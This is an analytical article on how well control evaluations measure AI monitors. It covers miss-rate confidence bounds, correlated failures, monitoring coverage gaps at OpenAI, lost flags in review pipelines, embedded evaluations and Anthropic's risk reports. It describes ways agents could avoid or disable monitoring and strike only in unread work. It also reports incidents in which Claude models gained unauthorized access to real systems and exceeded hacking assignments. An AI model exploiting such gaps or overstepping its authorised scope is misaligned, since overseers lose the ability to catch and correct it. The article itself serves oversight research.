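Suppose a monitor catches all of 150 independent test attacks. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, since a monitor that misses 1% of such attacks has a 22% chance of catching 150 in a row. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate p at which a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

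(1 − p)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 2%

If a monitor catches every attack in a test, dividing 3 by the number of attacks approximates the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate. If the true miss rate is 2%, an agent that makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting at least one past the monitor. A monitor with a perfect test result may therefore still be likely to miss at least one of 50 attempts.

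The 64% is the pessimistic end of the range consistent with the test results. Someone who thought every miss rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before the test would now put the chance of at least one miss in 50 attempts at about 25%. That starting assumption is arbitrary, but the example shows that an upper bound can be far above a best guess.

| Test attacks, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | Chance of at least one miss in 50 attempts at that rate |
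|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 64% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

To be 95% confident that the chance of the monitor missing any of the agent's attacks is below 5%, an evaluator needs about 58 test attacks for every attack the agent will attempt, and the monitor must catch them all. With 150 test attacks, a single miss would raise the 95% upper bound on the miss rate from 2% to 3.1%.

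The 50 attempts are invented, since a control evaluation can't show how often a deployed agent would try.

### When failures come together

The calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent and that the test attacks come from the same population as the real ones. It also assumes that the agent and the monitor stay the same after the test.

Test attacks are often not fully independent. If the 150 attacks are 15 variations on each of ten ideas, and the monitor catches either all or none of the variations on each idea, the evaluator has only ten independent results. The upper bound is then 26% instead of 2%.

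A perfect score makes this problem hard to detect. Resampling whole tasks normally widens the interval when outcomes cluster by task, but if all 150 attacks were caught, every resample contains only caught attacks. With no misses, the evaluator can't estimate how strongly misses cluster and has to argue for independence based on how the attacks were made.

Real attacks can also be correlated, with a different effect. Suppose a monitor always misses one type of attack, which makes up 2% of all attacks, and catches everything else. If an agent picks a type at random for each of 50 attempts, the chance of at least one miss is 64%, as before. If 50 copies of the agent all settle on the same type, the monitor has a 98% chance of catching every attempt and a 2% chance of missing all 50. The expected number of misses is one in both cases. The first case is worse if a single success would be catastrophic,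 and the second is worse if the harm builds up with each success.

Correlated errors also matter when a company uses two monitors. If each misses 2% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 0.04% of attacks get past both. But if the second monitor catches only half of the attacks the first one misses, the combined miss rate is 1%. This is plausible because language models often make the same mistakes.

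### What the monitor never reads

A monitor's miss rate measures only how often it fails to flag harmful transcripts that it reads. Inside a company, a harmful act can go unnoticed in three other ways. The monitor may never read the transcript. The agent may exploit a weakness in the surrounding system, such as a setting that disables monitoring. Or a human reviewer may wrongly dismiss the monitor's flag.

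Coverage can easily matter more than the miss rate. If a monitor reads 85% of agents' activity and misses 1% of the harmful acts in it, the share of harmful acts that go unflagged is:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.01 = 0.1585, or about 16%

Almost 95% of those unflagged acts are in activity the monitor never read. A perfect monitor would lower the total only to 15%, but raising coverage to 95% would lower it to about 6%.

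Some of the best public evidence on coverage comes from OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research spent three weeks there from July 21. They had access to internal code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff. They mainly investigated how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring.

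Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that an estimated 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only models that match or exceed GPT-5.5. If harmful acts were spread evenly over all the traffic, a monitor that missed only 1% of those in the eligible share would still leave between 7% and 26% of all harmful acts unflagged.

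Some traffic that is eligible for monitoring goes unmonitored. In *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, Constantin (2026) reports that 99.2% of traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible. But a gap in the system left about 10% of that eligible traffic unmonitored from May to July, so the monitor read about 89% of all Codex traffic. OpenAI's staff had noticed the gap before the outside reviewers arrived and fixed it during the review. When the review began, the monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning training runs.

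The two visitors found several ways agents could, in principle, have avoided monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not evaluated this. They also did not evaluate changes already under way in July, so OpenAI's monitoring coverage may be better now.

These percentages are shares of traffic, and harmful acts may be distributed differently. If an agent could tell which of its work went unread, it might do harm only in that work, and 99.2% coverage would offer no protection. Developers should therefore report coverage separately for each kind of work, especially work that gives agents access to model weights or to the training of other models.

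Gaps can also last a long time before anyone notices them. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that a classifier had had a gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document. That gap concerned chemical and biological misuse, not misaligned agents, but the same problem applies. A test of the classifier on sample requests could easily have missed the gap, because it would have measured how well the classifier worked when it was running.

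### What happens after a flag

GovAI, an AI governance nonprofit, argues in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of offline monitoring from what Anthropic and OpenAI publish. An offline monitor reviews an agent's actions after they have happened.

GovAI criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag test attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a reviewer sees it. The table uses invented rates for 10,000 harmful acts to show how much this could matter.

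| Stage | Rate | Harmful acts remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads the transcript | 85% | 8,500 | 1,500 |
| Monitor flags it | 99% | 8,415 | 85 |
| Filters pass it to a reviewer | 80% | 6,732 | 1,683 |
| Reviewer escalates it | 90% | 6,059 | 673 |

In this example, about 39% of the harmful acts go unnoticed, including fewer than 1% that the monitor itself misses. A company that published only the 99% figure would be reporting the stage of the process that performed best.

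OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. Suppose there are 20 obvious cases and 80 subtle ones. Employees notice 15 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones, while the monitor catches all the obvious cases and half of the subtle ones. The monitor then flags all 15 cases that employees flagged, but only 60% of all cases.

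GovAI recommends that companies report the share of activity they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of test attacks that reach human review, and the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate. With these figures, readers could fill in a table like the one above. The share that reviewers escalate could be low, since human readers did poorly on the SHADE-Arena transcripts, though a reviewer who has been told where to look has an easier job.

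GovAI says companies should also report how long detection takes. In an incident at OpenAI that Rein (2026) cites in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run ended two and a half hours after that. This may be fast enough to undo changes to a codebase, but not to get back a file that an agent has already sent out of the company, even though both cases count equally toward a catch rate.

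GovAI's last recommendation is that companies make their test attacks similar to those a misaligned agent might make, because otherwise the other figures mean little. This is the hardest recommendation to follow because, according to AISI, showing that test attacks represent real ones is a difficult, unsolved problem. A company could therefore publish everything else GovAI asks for and still not know its miss rate in deployment.

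### What outside evaluators could check

Coverage, filters and reviewers are all inside the company, so an outsider with access only to the finished model can't test them. Apollo Research wants "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims about safety. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, set out six claims about monitoring for such evaluators to test. They begin with these:

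- **Coverage:** the developer has monitors in all of its internal deployments.
- **Capability:** if an agent began operating inside the company outside the developer's control, the monitors would detect it.
- **Trust:** the monitors themselves can be trusted.

A control evaluation mostly provides evidence about capability. To measure coverage, evaluators need records of what agents did and what the monitor read. One unmonitored deployment is enough to refute a claim that all deployments are monitored, so OpenAI could not have truthfully made that claim in July.

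Control evaluations normally assume that the monitor is trying to catch attacks as well as it can. A monitor with a harmful goal of its own might perform well in the test and then let real attacks through, and a high catch rate would not reveal this. This is a concern because developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out sandboxes and other measures that limit damage. They ask whether anyone would notice an agent that was subverting its monitor, and whether the developer would disclose the incident appropriately. A developer could therefore satisfy all six claims and still suffer serious harm before anyone responded.

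The monitoring claims build on four broader claims from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026): training did not reward the model for subverting its developer, it showed no tendency to do so in strong tests, it never attempted it during internal deployment, and monitoring would detect any reasoning about it.

The claim about internal deployment depends heavily on the whole detection process. Suppose 39% of harmful acts go unnoticed, as in the table, and the company has found none. If an agent had made four independent attempts, the chance that all went unnoticed would be about 2%. So even mediocre monitoring can provide good evidence that an agent isn't attacking often. It provides much less evidence that the agent has never attacked, and almost none if the agent attacks only where nobody is looking.

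Apollo Research has begun to pilot embedded evaluations at OpenAI. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work there for four months and has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If the team reports no problems, readers will need to know what it could not examine in order to interpret that finding.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A four-month visit can show how a monitoring system works at the time, but developers change their systems often,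 as OpenAI was doing while METR and Redwood were there.

### How much monitoring contributes to a safety argument

Anthropic's August risk report bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims. Scores for attackers support the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims concern the models' tendencies, such as the claim that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment.

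Monitoring matters most for the claims that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model turned out to be misaligned. Anthropic considers it likely that they would if it knew about the misalignment or if the misalignment appeared only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were both unknown and pervasive. The safety argument would be much weaker if it rested on the safeguards alone.

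METR's outside review reached a similar view. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

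After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports GovAI's criticism, because a reader who had only the published figures would have judged the monitoring too favorably.

METR's review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review.

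An argument that models are safe because their capabilities are limited needs frequent updating. In November 2026, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was based on much more access and concerned a different danger, AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If limited capabilities are no longer enough to justify confidence, the argument will have to rest more on monitoring, which METR did not find convincing enough to rely on.

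The decline in monitorability that AISI reported adds to the difficulty, because a miss rate measured on one model's attacks is likely to underestimate the miss rate on its successor's attacks unless the monitor improves too.

### Checking against real incidents

Real incidents avoid some of the problems with test attacks. The model did something it shouldn't have without an evaluator assigning it a side task, so the transcript contains no traces of such an instruction. The actions and their consequences are real, so nobody has to argue that the environment is realistic enough. A developer can run its current monitor on these transcripts and see whether it flags them.

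Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests. The scan missed the fourth because the search for relevant transcripts had left out a set in which the model also had internet access, so a better monitor reading the same 141,000 transcripts would have missed it too.

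Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but proves little about the search's miss rate. By the same calculation as for the 150 test attacks, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 53%. This bound assumes the four cases are independent, but all of them happened in tests built by the same partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic also knew what these incidents looked like when it ran the search. An incident that left no sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage.

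Another incident produced more runs, but they were not much more varied. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its assignment in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. If a monitor caught all nine, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 28%, and that bound would apply only to unsanctioned actions in exercises like this one.

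Known incidents are also a biased sample, because those that leave little evidence are less likely to be noticed. The record therefore makes models look worse at hiding misbehavior than they are. Rein points out that the recent incidents left a lot of evidence in the models' reasoning and in logs, and concludes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehavior from human reviewers. That may well be true, but the bias weakens the evidence for it.

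These incidents also don't closely resemble ordinary deployment. All of them occurred in hacking tests with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. The models were told to attack something, and they misbehaved by attacking real targets or going beyond the intended scope. Catching an agent that exceeds a hacking assignment is different from catching one that quietly weakens a security check while fixing a bug.

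The measurements also come from earlier models. Developers can replay a scenario with a new model, but the new model may recognize the test. When AISI replayed the Mythos 5 scenario, newer Claude models attacked less and wrote more often that they were being tested. They may have attacked less because they behave better or because they are better at telling that the situation isn't real.

The absence of incidents is even weaker evidence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR was confident in this partly because the model had been deployed for several weeks without a major incident. The fourth incident in Anthropic's later assessment involved an early version of the same model. It happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Because it happened in a test, it doesn't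 contradict what METR wrote about deployment, but it shows that an incident can go unnoticed in a company's own records for more than six months.

Evaluators can produce thousands of test attacks with the newest model, but they don't know how well these represent real attacks. Real incidents help check this. If a monitor catches 99% of test attacks but misses two of four real incidents, the test attacks are probably too easy to catch, even though four cases are far too few to estimate the real miss rate.

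### Which claims the tests support

Control evaluations most firmly support claims that a monitor has a particular weakness. One confirmed miss is enough to establish such a claim, without any assumptions about sampling or how often agents attack.

Rankings of monitors are fairly reliable when they hold across several attack policies, because much of what makes test attacks unrealistic affects every monitor in the same way.

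The measurements also track change well if the suite, the scoring and either the attacker or the monitor stay fixed. Smaller changes take more attacks to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the uncaught share of attempts from 15% to 45%, like the one AISI reported, an evaluation needs about 36 independent attempts per model. For the same chance of detecting an increase in a miss rate from 2% to 4%, it needs about 1,140 successful attacks per model. A fixed suite also becomes less informative if developers keep adjusting their monitors to do well on it, because the scores can improve without any improvement on other attacks.

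The tests don't estimate how likely an undetected attack is in deployment, and none of these uses requires such an estimate. monika_j writes that one benchmark for monitors measures how good a monitor is against the best available stress tests, not "the probability of successful undetected attacks in deployment". The benchmark did not yet include attacks in which the agent chooses when to attack or several agents work together.

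A developer can make a claim about deployment that is conditional on stated assumptions. For example, if the monitor reads 95% of activity, its miss rate is at the 2% upper bound, and real attacks are as easy to catch as the test attacks and spread evenly over all activity, then each attempt has a 6.9% chance of going unflagged. Across ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one goes unflagged is 51%. The developer can check the 95% against its own logs, and can lower the 2% bound by running more test attacks, provided the monitor catches them. It has no comparable way to check whether real attacks would resemble the test attacks, or how many attempts, if any, an agent would make.
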